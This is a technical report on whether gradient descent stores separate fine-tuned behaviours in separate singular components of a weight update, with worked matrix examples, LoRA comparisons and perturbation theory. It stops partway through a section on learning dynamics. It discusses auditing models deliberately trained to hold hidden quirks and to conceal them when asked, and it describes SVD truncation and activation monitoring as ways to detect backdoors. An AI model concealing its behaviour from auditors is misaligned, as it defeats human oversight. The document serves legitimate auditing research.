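# Does gradient descent store distinct behaviours in separate singular components of a weight update?

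## Weight updates, singular components and the question

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Most of what it has learned is stored in its weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each layer has several. A weight matrix W maps one list of numbers to another. The input activation x encodes what earlier layers have computed from the text so far. Multiplying x by W gives the output activation Wx, which later layers use.

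Gradient descent sets the weights. For a batch of examples it computes how the model's error would respond to a small change in each weight, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Developers first run this procedure on a huge body of general text. They then usually continue on a smaller and narrower set of examples, to make the model follow instructions, say, or refuse dangerous requests. This continuation is fine-tuning. It leaves each weight matrix somewhat different from the one it started from, and the difference is the weight update:

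ΔW = W_post − W_base

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) show in *Watch the Weights* that, for a given input activation a, the output of the fine-tuned layer differs from that of the base layer by exactly ΔW·a, where ΔW is the weight update. Anyone who has both sets of weights therefore has a complete record of what fine-tuning did to the network, but that record consists of many matrices of numbers that nobody can read directly.

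### The singular value decomposition

One way to get a grip on such a matrix is to split it into simpler ones. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a singular component. It measures how far the input points along a direction v (the right singular vector), multiplies the result by a strength σ (the singular value), and adds that multiple of a direction u (the left singular vector) to the output. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. By convention, the strongest component comes first.

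A two-by-two matrix is enough to see this at work:

```
[3  0]     [1.5  1.5]     [ 1.5  -1.5]
[4  5]  =  [4.5  4.5]  +  [-0.5   0.5]
```

The first piece has strength σ₁ = √45, about 6.7, with input direction (1, 1) and output direction (1, 3). The second has strength σ₂ = √5, about 2.2, with input direction (1, −1) and output direction (3, −1). (The formula scales these vectors to length one, but the example does not.) The input (1, 1) activates only the first piece and gives the output (3, 9). The input (1, −1) activates only the second and gives (3, −1). An input such as (1, 0) activates both, and the output (3, 4) is the sum of (1.5, 4.5) from the first piece and (1.5, −0.5) from the second.

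The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, here two. Rank truncation keeps the few strongest components and drops the rest, so truncating the example to rank one leaves only the first piece. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that no other matrix of the same rank is closer to the original, measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. In the example, the squared entries add up to 50, and the first piece accounts for 45 of that. The theorem does not guarantee that truncation best preserves the model's behaviour. How much a component matters when the model runs depends on both σ and how strongly real activations point along v, and the activations cannot be determined from ΔW alone.

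Plain rank is a poor summary of a real update, because a component of strength 0.0001 counts for as much as one of strength 10. Researchers often use the stable rank instead:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The textbook *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) notes that the stable rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank and, unlike the ordinary rank, changes smoothly when the matrix changes a little. Rudelson and Vershynin had earlier called the same ratio the "numerical rank" in *Sampling from large matrices*. Altaf (2026) explains in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that the stable rank is 1 divided by the top component's share of the total squared size. A stable rank of 1.5 means that 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the squared size is in the first component.

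Singular values of 10, 7 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.5, since (100 + 49 + 1)/100 = 1.5, and so do one singular value of 10 and fifty of 1. A stable rank between 1 and 2 means that the largest component accounts for more than half of the sum of squared singular values. It doesn't imply that the update has about two components, let alone that the model learned about two things.

### Features as directions

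Every matrix has an SVD, even a table of random numbers, so a singular component need not mean anything. The idea that the components of ΔW might be meaningful relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents a feature of its input, such as the sentiment of a film review, as a direction in activation space. If so, a component that reads along v could detect one feature, and the direction u that it writes could be another feature for later layers to use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which several language models represent on a circle. The survey lists many cases that support the weak version, including refusal and sycophancy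 (telling users what they want to hear). Whether a linear readout works can depend on which feature is chosen. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, simple linear readouts distinguished white discs from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my disc" from "your disc" with 99% accuracy. Even where features are directions, they need not be at right angles to one another, especially if a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

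### LoRA and full fine-tuning

How many singular components an update can have depends on how the fine-tuning was done. In full fine-tuning every weight may change, and ΔW can have any rank up to the size of the matrix. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only a correction made of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

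h = W₀x + BAx

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is a small number that the developer picks. The update is ΔW = BA (up to a constant scaling factor), so it has at most r singular components. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 16,000. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change needed to adapt a model has a low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, whose matrices allow a rank of 12,288, they found that an r of one or two could be enough.

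The r columns of B, paired with the r rows of A, also split ΔW into rank-one pieces. These are not its singular components, because training does not keep the columns or the rows orthogonal. Finding the singular components requires multiplying B by A and taking the singular value decomposition of the product.

LoRA often trains a model as well as full fine-tuning does. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. In reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards instead of worked examples, it matched full fine-tuning even at r = 1. It fell behind when the dataset exceeded the capacity of its thin matrices.

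However, LoRA and full fine-tuning can perform equally well and still change the structure of the weights differently. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, decomposed the whole weight matrix before and after training, rather than ΔW. LoRA had added strong new singular vectors that resembled none of the old ones. Full fine-tuning almost never added such vectors among the ten strongest, and mostly made small adjustments to existing ones.

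The updates from full fine-tuning and LoRA can differ just as sharply. Altaf fully fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 10,000 instruction examples. In the average matrix, 97% of the singular values of ΔW exceeded one hundredth of the largest, close to the 99.6% for pure noise. The top component held 4.2% of the squared size, compared with 0.6% for noise and two thirds in the worked example above. LoRA updates can be concentrated in fewer components than r allows. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping raised r from 1 to the full width of the layer and found that the stable rank of ΔW stayed within a narrow range. A finding about the top component therefore describes most of a LoRA update but might describe only a twentieth of an update from full fine-tuning.

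### The question

This report's question came from a 2026 experiment in auditing, which means searching a model for behaviour that its makers have hidden or failed to notice. Researchers practise auditing on models that have been deliberately given a flaw, and *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 such models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, or quirks, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at a particular AI company. Each was also trained not to disclose its quirk when asked. All of them use LoRA, so every ΔW combines at least two learned behaviours, the quirk and its concealment.

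*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents SVD rank truncation, a method that computes ΔW for each weight matrix, keeps only its strongest singular component, and adds that component back to the base model. The researchers then question the resulting model. In an informal write-up, they explained that the idea came from the singular values of one model trained to have a quirk and conceal it, where most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They guessed that the strongest component held the quirk and the weaker ones held the concealment. If so, truncation to rank one would produce a model with the quirk but without the concealment. They called this guess speculative and acknowledged that there is "no strong theoretical reason" for gradient descent to put distinct behaviours into cleanly separable components. Questioning the truncated models revealed many of their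 quirks, though far more readily after one kind of quirk training than after another.

According to the paper's abstract, the results show that behavioural changes from fine-tuning are "geometrically concentrated". This is a weaker property than the guess requires, because an update can be concentrated in one component whether that component holds one behaviour or several. There is also no single "strongest component", because each weight matrix has its own SVD. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B has 168 matrices in its attention and feed-forward layers, so truncation to rank one keeps 168 components that training adjusted together. For the guess to hold as stated, the quirk has to be in the strongest component of most of the matrices that matter.

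The small matrix from before shows what can go wrong. Suppose it is the sum of two lessons. Lesson A reads the first input coordinate and writes (3, 4); lesson B reads the second and writes (0, 5):

```
[3  0]     [3  0]     [0  0]
[4  5]  =  [4  0]  +  [0  5]
```

The lessons are equally large and respond to entirely different inputs, but the SVD recovers neither of them. Its two components have input directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), so each responds as strongly to A's input as to B's. After truncation to rank one, the lessons are indistinguishable because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce (1.5, 4.5). The SVD fails to separate the lessons because their outputs, (3, 4) and (0, 5), point in similar directions, while the SVD requires its components' outputs to be at right angles. If lesson A's output were (6, 0) instead, the SVD would recover both lessons exactly.

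The SVD always splits a weight update into orthogonal components, but whether these correspond to separate behaviours depends on how training stored the behaviours. The question is whether, when a network learns several behaviours during fine-tuning, gradient descent stores each one in its own singular components.

### What depends on the answer

The question matters in practice for auditing models whose training outsiders cannot inspect. Zhong and Raghunathan report that more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single open model, Llama-2 7B, were available for download by July 2025, and model weights are seldom released with their full training data. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) add that even public training data can be too large to work through, and that weight changes are not generally interpretable as they stand. If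 each behaviour had its own component, an auditor could examine the singular vectors one by one to find out what each does, without having to guess beforehand what to look for. If components mix behaviours, the singular vectors still show where the model changed, but an auditor who gives each one a single label will mislabel some of them.

Monitoring can work even if each singular component does not store a single distinct behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan compare a running model's activations with the top singular vectors of ΔW and raise a flag when the match leaves its normal range. A direction that responds to a hidden trigger phrase can help detect it even if the direction also encodes something else, provided that other content is rarely active in ordinary use. Their method monitors 40 directions per layer at once, so it does not depend on the behaviour being in any particular one.

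Mixed components do the most harm in editing, because deleting a component deletes everything in it. Some such edits do seem to work. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii removed the weak components of ΔW from three models fine-tuned for classification. The models relied less on spurious cues in the data, by up to a factor of five on one benchmark, and lost under two percentage points of accuracy. Like the audit, this edit relies on the main lesson being in the strong components and a secondary one in the weak components. To remove a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, a developer may instead have to assume that it is in the strong components and delete those, which could do much more damage to everything else the model learned.

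## What it would mean for behaviours to be separable

The small matrix in the previous section combined two lessons that responded to entirely different inputs, and the SVD still mixed them. How much that matters depends on what kind of separation one hopes for. To compare the possibilities, suppose that fine-tuning has taught a model to flatter the user and to refuse dangerous requests, and that each behaviour adds one rank-one term to a weight matrix:

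ΔW = a·p₁q₁ᵀ + b·p₂q₂ᵀ

Flattery reads the input along q₁ and writes the output along p₁, with strength a. Refusal reads along q₂ and writes along p₂, with strength b. All four vectors have length one. Real behaviours probably need many terms in many matrices, so this is close to the easiest possible case.

Geometric separation means that the two input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the two output directions. It depends only on the vectors, so anyone who knows them can check it without running the model.

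Two behaviours are causally separate if deleting one singular component of ΔW changes the model's score on a measure of one behaviour but not on a measure of the other. One such measure is the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses.

Blind recovery means finding each behaviour's component from ΔW alone, without examples of flattery or refusal. An auditor looking for hidden behaviours needs blind recovery, but causal separation is enough for a developer who wants to delete a known behaviour.

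Two behaviours can be geometrically separate without being causally separate, and causally separate without being blindly recoverable.

### The favourable case

Let flattery read and write along (1, 0) with strength 3, and let refusal read and write along (0, 1) with strength 1:

```
[3  0]     [3  0]     [0  0]
[0  1]  =  [0  0]  +  [0  1]
```

The right-hand side is already an SVD because the directions are orthogonal and the strengths are positive, and it is the only SVD because the strengths differ. Truncating it to rank one keeps all of the flattery and none of the refusal. The auditing researchers hoped for an outcome like this.

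Even here, the signs of u and v are not fixed. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reversing both signs together leaves the component unchanged. An SVD program may therefore return (−1, 0) as flattery's input direction, and someone who looks for text that activates this vector will find the text that flattery responds to least.

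### Directions 60° apart

Now let the two behaviours overlap. Each still reads and writes along the same direction, but refusal's direction is (0.5, 0.866), which is 60° from flattery's (1, 0). Flattery has strength 2 and refusal has strength 1:

```
[2  0]     [0.25   0.433]     [2.25   0.433]
[0  0]  +  [0.433  0.75 ]  =  [0.433  0.75 ]
```

The sum is a symmetric matrix, and its singular values are the numbers λ for which some direction u satisfies ΔW·u = λu. In a two-by-two matrix these two numbers add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 3, and multiply to the determinant, here 2.25 × 0.75 − 0.433² = 1.5. They therefore solve λ² − 3λ + 1.5 = 0, which gives

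σ₁ = (3 + √3)/2 ≈ 2.37 and σ₂ = (3 − √3)/2 ≈ 0.63

If the top component points at an angle φ from flattery's direction, then

tan 2φ = (2 × 0.433)/(2.25 − 0.75) ≈ 0.577, so 2φ = 30° and φ = 15°

The top component lies 15° from flattery and 45° from refusal. The other component must be at right angles to it, so it lies 75° from flattery and, like the top component, 45° from refusal.

We can measure the effect of truncation by feeding in each behaviour's input direction and measuring the response along its output direction. For refusal, the full update gives a response of 1.5. The top component alone gives σ₁ × cos²45° = 2.37 × 0.5 ≈ 1.18, which is 79% of the full response.

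| Part of ΔW that remains | Flattery's response to its own input | Refusal's response to its own input |
|---|---|---|
| Both components | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| Top component only | 2.21 (98%) | 1.18 (79%) |
| Weaker component only | 0.04 (2%) | 0.32 (21%) |

Flattery and refusal are not causally separate in this update. Truncating the update to rank one leaves most of the refusal in place. Deleting the top component removes flattery, but it also removes 79% of refusal.

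The 79% includes interference from flattery. Of the full response of 1.5, only 1 comes from refusal's own term. The other 0.5 arises because refusal's input points partly along flattery's input direction, and flattery's output points partly along refusal's output direction. Refusal's input produces p₁ + p₂ under the full update and about 1.37p₁ + 0.5p₂ after truncation, so truncation halves the coefficient of refusal's output, p₂, and increases that of flattery's output, p₁.

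The effect fades gradually as the directions move apart. With the same strengths but an angle of 80° instead of 60°, truncation keeps about 20% of refusal's response, and it removes the response completely only at 90°.

Similar overlaps occur in model merging, which adds together the updates of separately fine-tuned models. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that the singular components of two tasks, placed side by side, do not form an SVD of the sum, because vectors from different tasks may overlap. *When Shared Knowledge Hurts* (2026) describes how adding updates counts the shared directions repeatedly and inflates the largest singular values. In the example, flattery has strength 2 but the top component has strength 2.37, and the extra 0.37 comes from refusal. In *AdaRank* (2025), the researchers merged the updates of all tasks but one, then added singular components of the remaining task. Adding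 its top component was often a poor choice, because the interference with the other tasks could outweigh the gain.

### Orthogonal directions that still affect each other

If overlap causes the trouble, right angles might seem to be the cure. There is a theorem in favour of this. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, study isolated interventions, in which changing one feature inside a model leaves the effects of the others alone. They bound how far a real intervention departs from an isolated one. Part of the bound comes from errors that were there before anyone intervened. The part that the intervention adds is proportional to

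δ² × (sum of the squared overlaps between the changed feature and all the others)

where δ is the size of the change and the overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Two directions 60° apart contribute a squared overlap of 0.25, at 80° the figure is 0.03, and at 90° it is zero.

Miller and colleagues also tried this on a language model, Gemma 2 2B. They inserted a dictionary of 65,536 feature directions halfway through the network and fine-tuned the rest of the model around it, penalising overlap between the directions. They then replaced the feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua". Given an arithmetic problem about how many pages Mike writes in a year, the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer, 624. Interventions were more isolated with the penalty than without it. The features overlapped most when there was no penalty, so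 they did not move closer to right angles on their own.

However, the theorem assumes that the model is linear from the features up to the point where it turns scores into probabilities, and real networks are not. Most language models, for instance, rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to the next layer. In the favourable case, with strengths 3 and 1 and perfect right angles, a prompt that calls on both behaviours equally gives the input (1, 1). The update then produces (3, 1), which becomes (0.95, 0.32) after rescaling to length one. If the flattery component is deleted, the update produces (0, 1), which rescaling leaves unchanged. The refusal signal has therefore risen from 0.32 to 1, although the refusal component is the same as before. A real activation contains much more than these two signals, so the change would be smaller, but there is no reason for it to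 be zero.

In experiments on refusal, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one of two orthogonal directions still weakened the other in later layers.

How often such interactions matter depends on which prompts people write. A user who wants help with something dangerous may also want praise, which would activate both input directions at once. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that orthogonality does not determine whether the activity along two directions is statistically independent. The proof uses activations spread evenly over a sphere. The coordinate axes are at right angles, but a large value on one axis forces the others to be small because the total length is fixed.

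Some researchers measure the cosine between two whole weight updates, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. This is weaker than geometric separation. For two rank-one terms, the cosine is the product of two others:

cosine of the updates = (p₁·p₂) × (q₁·q₂)

The cosine between two lessons' updates is zero if either their inputs or their outputs are at right angles, but geometric separation requires both to be at right angles. The two lessons in the previous section's matrix had a cosine of exactly zero, and the SVD still mixed them.

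A near-zero cosine can also be an artefact of LoRA. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained 150 LoRA updates of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on one Wikipedia article and questions about it. Over all 11,175 pairs, the cosine between updates averaged 0.0066 and never exceeded 0.013. Yet the updates all made the model better at extracting answers from whatever text was in the prompt. With an article in the prompt, an update trained on some other, random article gave 82% of the improvement that the article's own update gave. Facts did not transfer: when the model had to fill in blanks without seeing the article, the random update gave only 2% of the improvement, which is indistinguishable from none.

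Pulici and colleagues attribute the small cosines to LoRA's random initialisation. LoRA starts from a random matrix A, which determines the few input directions the update can respond to at first, and two random sets of eight directions out of several thousand hardly overlap. By their calculation, even two updates that received identical gradients would have a cosine of only about 0.0018 if they started from different random matrices. The measured cosine of 0.0066 is nearly four times that, so the updates were more alike than chance would make them.

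Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, forced the outputs of pairs of updates to an image generator to be orthogonal. They trained 30 LoRA updates, one per subject, and combined them in pairs using random masks, so that each output coordinate received a contribution from at most one update. The control used random masks that could overlap. Judges asked which picture better represented both subjects preferred the orthogonal version to the control in 52.7% of cases, which is close to chance. They preferred simple addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of cases, apparently because the masks lowered image quality. The experiment imposed orthogonality after training, on randomly chosen coordinates, so a network that learns orthogonal directions during training might do better.

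Orthogonality can still be useful. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that the average accuracy of merged LoRA updates dropped significantly when the updates were less orthogonal to one another. The two results are compatible if orthogonality improves accuracy by keeping contributions from cancelling or adding up, but doesn't give each contribution its own meaning.

### Equal strengths and other ambiguities

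Suppose now that everything has gone well. The behaviours are orthogonal, and later layers keep them apart, so that deleting one term changes one behaviour only. Blind recovery can still fail. Give flattery and refusal the same strength, 2:

```
[2  0]     [2  0]     [0  0]        [1  1]     [ 1  -1]
[0  2]  =  [0  0]  +  [0  2]   =    [1  1]  +  [-1   1]
```

Both sums are valid SVDs with singular values 2 and 2. The components of one sum are the behaviours. The components of the other read along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so each responds equally strongly to flattery's input and to refusal's. There are infinitely many more. For any angle θ, the directions

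u₁ = cos θ·p₁ + sin θ·p₂ and u₂ = −sin θ·p₁ + cos θ·p₂

together with the same combinations of q₁ and q₂, give another valid SVD, because the cross terms cancel when one adds the two components. A program returns one of these, and which one depends on details of the algorithm. Someone with labelled examples of flattery can try different angles until one component controls flattery and nothing else. Someone with only ΔW has no reason to prefer one angle to another.

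Unequal strengths make the SVD unique, but they do not make it right. The favourable matrix, with its 3 and 1, is also this sum:

```
[3  0]     [0.75  0.75]     [ 2.25  -0.75]
[0  1]  =  [0.75  0.75]  +  [-0.75   0.25]
```

These two terms have strengths 1.5 and 2.5, and their directions, (1, 1) and (3, −1), are about 63° apart. If training had put flattery in one of them and refusal in the other, ΔW would be the same matrix as in the favourable case. The SVD would still give two orthogonal components, but neither would correspond to either behaviour. No method that uses only ΔW can distinguish the two training histories.

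The ambiguity is general. Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, describe it for any product of two thin matrices. If U and V have r columns each, then for every invertible r-by-r matrix R

UVᵀ = (UR)(VR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

where R⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of R. Each R gives a different list of r rank-one pieces with the same sum. The SVD picks the list in which both sets of directions are orthogonal, which is the right choice if the behaviours are orthogonal and the wrong one otherwise.

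Statisticians have long known this problem from looking for hidden causes in data, since several sets of causes can explain the same observations. Miller and colleagues note that further information, such as data from interventions, can settle which set is correct. Labelled prompts give such information to researchers looking for safety directions, but an auditor working blind doesn't have it.

### Noise and close singular values

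Exact ties between singular values are unlikely in a trained network. Near ties are a more serious worry because a small disturbance can then rotate the singular vectors a long way. Training has many sources of disturbance, including the order of the examples, LoRA's random initialisation and whatever the model learned by accident. If E is the total disturbance, the measured update is the clean update plus E.

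Wedin proved in 1972 how far this can turn the singular vectors. In the form that Wang (2024), in *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations*, gives, the theorem implies for the top component

sin(angle of turn) ≤ ‖E‖ / (σ₁ − σ̃₂)

Here ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the disturbance, σ₁ is the largest singular value of the clean update, and σ̃₂ is the second-largest singular value of the measured update. The inequality holds for both u and v as long as the denominator is positive. The size of the disturbance matters only relative to the gap between σ₁ and σ̃₂.

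Take orthogonal behaviours with strengths 2.1 and 1.9, and a disturbance that adds 0.1 to each off-diagonal entry:

```
[2.1  0  ]     [0    0.1]     [2.1  0.1]
[0    1.9]  +  [0.1  0  ]  =  [0.1  1.9]
```

The disturbance has ‖E‖ = 0.1, about a twentieth of either strength. The measured matrix has singular values of about 2.14 and 1.86. The bound is 0.1/(2.1 − 1.859) ≈ 0.41, so the top component can turn by at most 24°. It actually turns by 22.5°, which changes it from pure flattery to a mix of 0.92 parts flattery and 0.38 parts refusal. With strengths of 3 and 1, the same disturbance would have turned it by less than 3°.

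Even a very small disturbance can turn the top direction substantially if the top two strengths are close enough. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives an example with strengths 1 + ε and 1 − ε, where a disturbance of about 1.4ε turns the top direction by 45°, however small ε is.

Components in the middle of the ranking are more easily disturbed than the top one because they have two neighbours instead of one. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) bounds how far a single singular vector can move, provided there are sizeable gaps between its singular value and those on both sides. Full fine-tuning makes such gaps rare because it can spread an update over nearly all the available components, as it did in Altaf's Qwen model. If a matrix has several hundred singular values between zero and the largest, the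 average gap between neighbours is well under 1% of the largest.

When two singular values are close, the plane spanned by their components is often more stable than the components themselves. Suppose the two largest singular values are 2.1 and 1.9 and the rest are near zero. A small disturbance can rotate the two components a long way within their plane, because their singular values differ by only 0.2. It can hardly tilt the plane, because the plane's stability depends on the much larger gap between 1.9 and the remaining values. An auditor might then be confident that the two components together contain flattery and refusal, but be unable to tell which direction in the plane corresponds to which behaviour.

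Wedin's bound is also a worst case. Wang proves a tighter one for a low-rank update with purely random noise. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whose noise entries have a typical size of τ, ‖E‖ is about 63τ, and Wedin's theorem requires a gap larger than that. In Wang's bound, for an update with two components, the gap is compared with only about 3τ, up to constant factors, and ‖E‖ is divided by the component's own strength rather than by the gap. Random noise therefore does much less damage than in the worst case. It is unclear how far this result carries over to real weight updates, because the rest of a weight update is partly learned, and learned content can line up with a behaviour in a way that random noise rarely does.

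Yu and colleagues report that the leading singular vectors of pretrained weight matrices hardly move during fine-tuning, though they move more in deeper layers and at lower ranks. They attribute this stability mainly to the update usually being small compared with the pretrained weights. In Wedin's terms, they treat W as the clean matrix and ΔW as the disturbance. Their finding therefore doesn't show that the singular vectors of ΔW are stable, and these can be unstable even when those of W hardly change.

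### Hundreds of matrices

So far there has been one matrix, but the updates of Pulici and colleagues changed 224, and the behaviours need not rank in the same order in all of them. Suppose flattery has strength 3 and refusal strength 1 in one layer, and the other way round in the next:

```
layer 10:  [3  0]        layer 11:  [1  0]
           [0  1]                   [0  3]
```

Flattery and refusal are perfectly separated within each layer, but the first component is flattery in layer 10 and refusal in layer 11. Truncating both layers to rank one therefore keeps only the layer 10 part of flattery and the layer 11 part of refusal. If flattery needs both layers, the truncated model may not flatter at all.

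Matching the components by strength therefore isn't safe, and matching them by direction is also difficult. Some matrices take longer lists of numbers as input than others, so their input directions cannot be compared. Even where the lengths agree, the same direction can mean different things at different depths. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the stream of activations running through a language model has no built-in coordinate system. Each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the layers that follow. Monitors built on singular vectors can avoid matching by watching each layer separately, but an edit aimed at one behaviour requires choosing a component in every matrix. With two components in each of 224 matrices, there are 2²²⁴ ways to choose, or roughly 10⁶⁷.

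*Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters* (2026) warns that the same singular value can be different evidence in layers of different sizes. A matrix of pure noise with entries of typical size τ has a largest singular value of about 63τ if it is 1,000 by 1,000, and about 126τ if it is 4,000 by 4,000. A singular value of 100τ therefore stands out from noise in the smaller matrix but could be noise in the larger one. *AdaRank* also found pronounced differences in the rank of updates from layer to layer, so keeping a fixed number of components, whether one or more, suits some layers poorly.

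### The same function with different weights

The last difficulty is that different weights can compute exactly the same function, but their updates have different SVDs. This would remain a problem even if training had no noise and the model had only one layer.

In a block with two weight matrices, W₁ turns the input into a list of hidden values, a fixed nonlinear function acts on each value separately, and W₂ combines the results. The order of the hidden values doesn't matter, so swapping two rows of W₁ and the two matching columns of W₂ leaves the output unchanged for every input. Wang and colleagues give an example where W₁ has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). After the swap, the block computes the same function, but no left singular vector of the new W₁ matches one of the old W₁ with a cosine above about 0.74.

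The consequences for ΔW are larger. Let that W₁ be the base matrix, and let fine-tuning add the favourable update with strengths 3 and 1. Then swap the rows of the fine-tuned matrix and subtract the base matrix from it:

```
base       fine-tuned     rows swapped     swapped - base
[1  2]     [4  2]         [3  5]           [2   3]
[3  4]     [3  5]         [4  2]           [1  -2]
```

With the matching swap in W₂, the swapped model behaves identically to the fine-tuned one. But the update is now a different matrix, and its SVD mostly describes the swap. The singular values are about 3.83 and 1.83, and the top component's input direction is 67.5° from flattery's and only 22.5° from refusal's.

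Swapping rows in both models at once would be harmless, since it would only reorder the entries of the output directions. Rescaling can do damage even when one treats both models alike. Many networks multiply each coordinate of an activation by a stored number, called a gain, just before a weight matrix. One can store the gains separately or multiply them into the columns of the matrix, and the function is the same either way. Suppose the gains are 1 and 4 and fine-tuning leaves them alone. With the gains stored separately, the favourable update looks like the matrix on the left. With the gains multiplied in, it looks like the one on the right:

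```
[3  0]        [3  0]
[0  1]        [0  4]
```

Truncating to rank one keeps flattery in the left-hand version and refusal in the right-hand version. Both versions have the same directions and keep the behaviours separate, but the behaviours' ranking depends on a choice that does not affect what either model does.

Attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, allow still more freedom. Each attention head applies a value matrix and then an output matrix, so only their product affects the result. Multiplying the output matrix by any invertible R and the value matrix by its inverse leaves the head's computation unchanged. Even doubling one matrix and halving the other changes the singular values of both updates. Taking the SVD of the change in the product avoids this problem. LoRA's own two factors don't cause it, because replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A leaves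 ΔW = BA, and therefore its singular components, unchanged.

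## Why gradient descent might learn one singular component at a time

Whether the singular components of ΔW match separate behaviours depends on how training builds ΔW. Theory, mostly about linear networks, gives good reason to think they might, because it predicts that gradient descent learns the singular components of its training data one after another, strongest first.

### The gradient of one weight matrix

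Let a layer compute h = Wx, and let δ be the direction in which a change in h would reduce the model's error fastest. Entry Wᵢⱼ affects only hᵢ, in proportion to xⱼ, so raising it reduces the error at a rate of δᵢxⱼ. One training example therefore asks for the change δxᵀ. This is an outer product, a rank-one matrix that reads the input along x and writes the output along δ. A step of gradient descent adds up these requests over the batch:

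ΔW = η(δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + δ₃x₃ᵀ + …)

where η is the learning rate. In a language model, every position in the text contributes a term. Later steps add more terms of the same kind, with errors that shrink as the model improves. (Adam, a very common optimiser, also rescales every entry separately, which changes the directions and can raise the rank.)

Suppose all flattery examples have inputs along q₁ and errors along p₁, and all refusal examples have inputs along q₂ and errors along p₂. The step is then a·p₁q₁ᵀ + b·p₂q₂ᵀ, the form the previous section assumed. The strength a is larger if flattery examples are more frequent or if the base model makes larger errors on them. If q₁ is orthogonal to q₂ and p₁ is orthogonal to p₂, the SVD of the step recovers the two behaviours' terms.

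Neither condition is guaranteed. Prompts that call for flattery and prompts that call for refusal share a lot, such as their language and the chat format. If the inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the first coordinate represents these shared features, they are only 60° apart.

### Learning one mode at a time

A single step says little about where training ends. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, followed the whole process in the simplest network with a hidden layer, one that computes W₂W₁x with no nonlinear function in between. With squared error as the training objective, only two summaries of the data matter: the correlations among inputs, Σxx (the sum of xxᵀ over examples), and the correlations between inputs and target outputs, Σyx (the sum of yxᵀ). For a small learning rate, gradient descent follows

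τ·dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)

τ·dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)W₁ᵀ

where τ sets the unit of time. The bracket is again a sum of error-times-input outer products.

Two assumptions make these equations solvable. One is that the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable in every direction, so that Σxx is the identity matrix. The data then enter only through the SVD of Σyx:

Σyx = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

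Each piece is a mode of the data. The other assumption is an aligned start. W₁ sends each input direction q to its own hidden direction r with strength a, W₂ sends r on to the matching output direction p with strength b, and the hidden directions are orthogonal. The product W₂W₁ is then a sum of terms ab·pqᵀ, and the bracket is a sum of terms (s − ab)·pqᵀ. Substituting these into the two equations gives, for each mode,

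τ·da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ·db/dt = a(s − ab)

Nothing in these equations refers to any other mode. If a and b start equal they stay equal, and the product rule gives an equation for the learned strength u = ab (a number here, not a singular vector):

τ·du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is small it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. The time it takes to get from a starting value u₀ to half of s is

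t = (τ/2s) × ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

For u₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 4 is half learned after (τ/8) × ln 3999 ≈ 1.04τ, while a mode with s = 1 takes (τ/2) × ln 999 ≈ 3.45τ. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached 0.8% of its target. If training stopped at 2τ, the strong mode would be fully learned and the weak one would be at 5%. The learned map would be almost exactly rank one, and its top component would be the strong mode alone.

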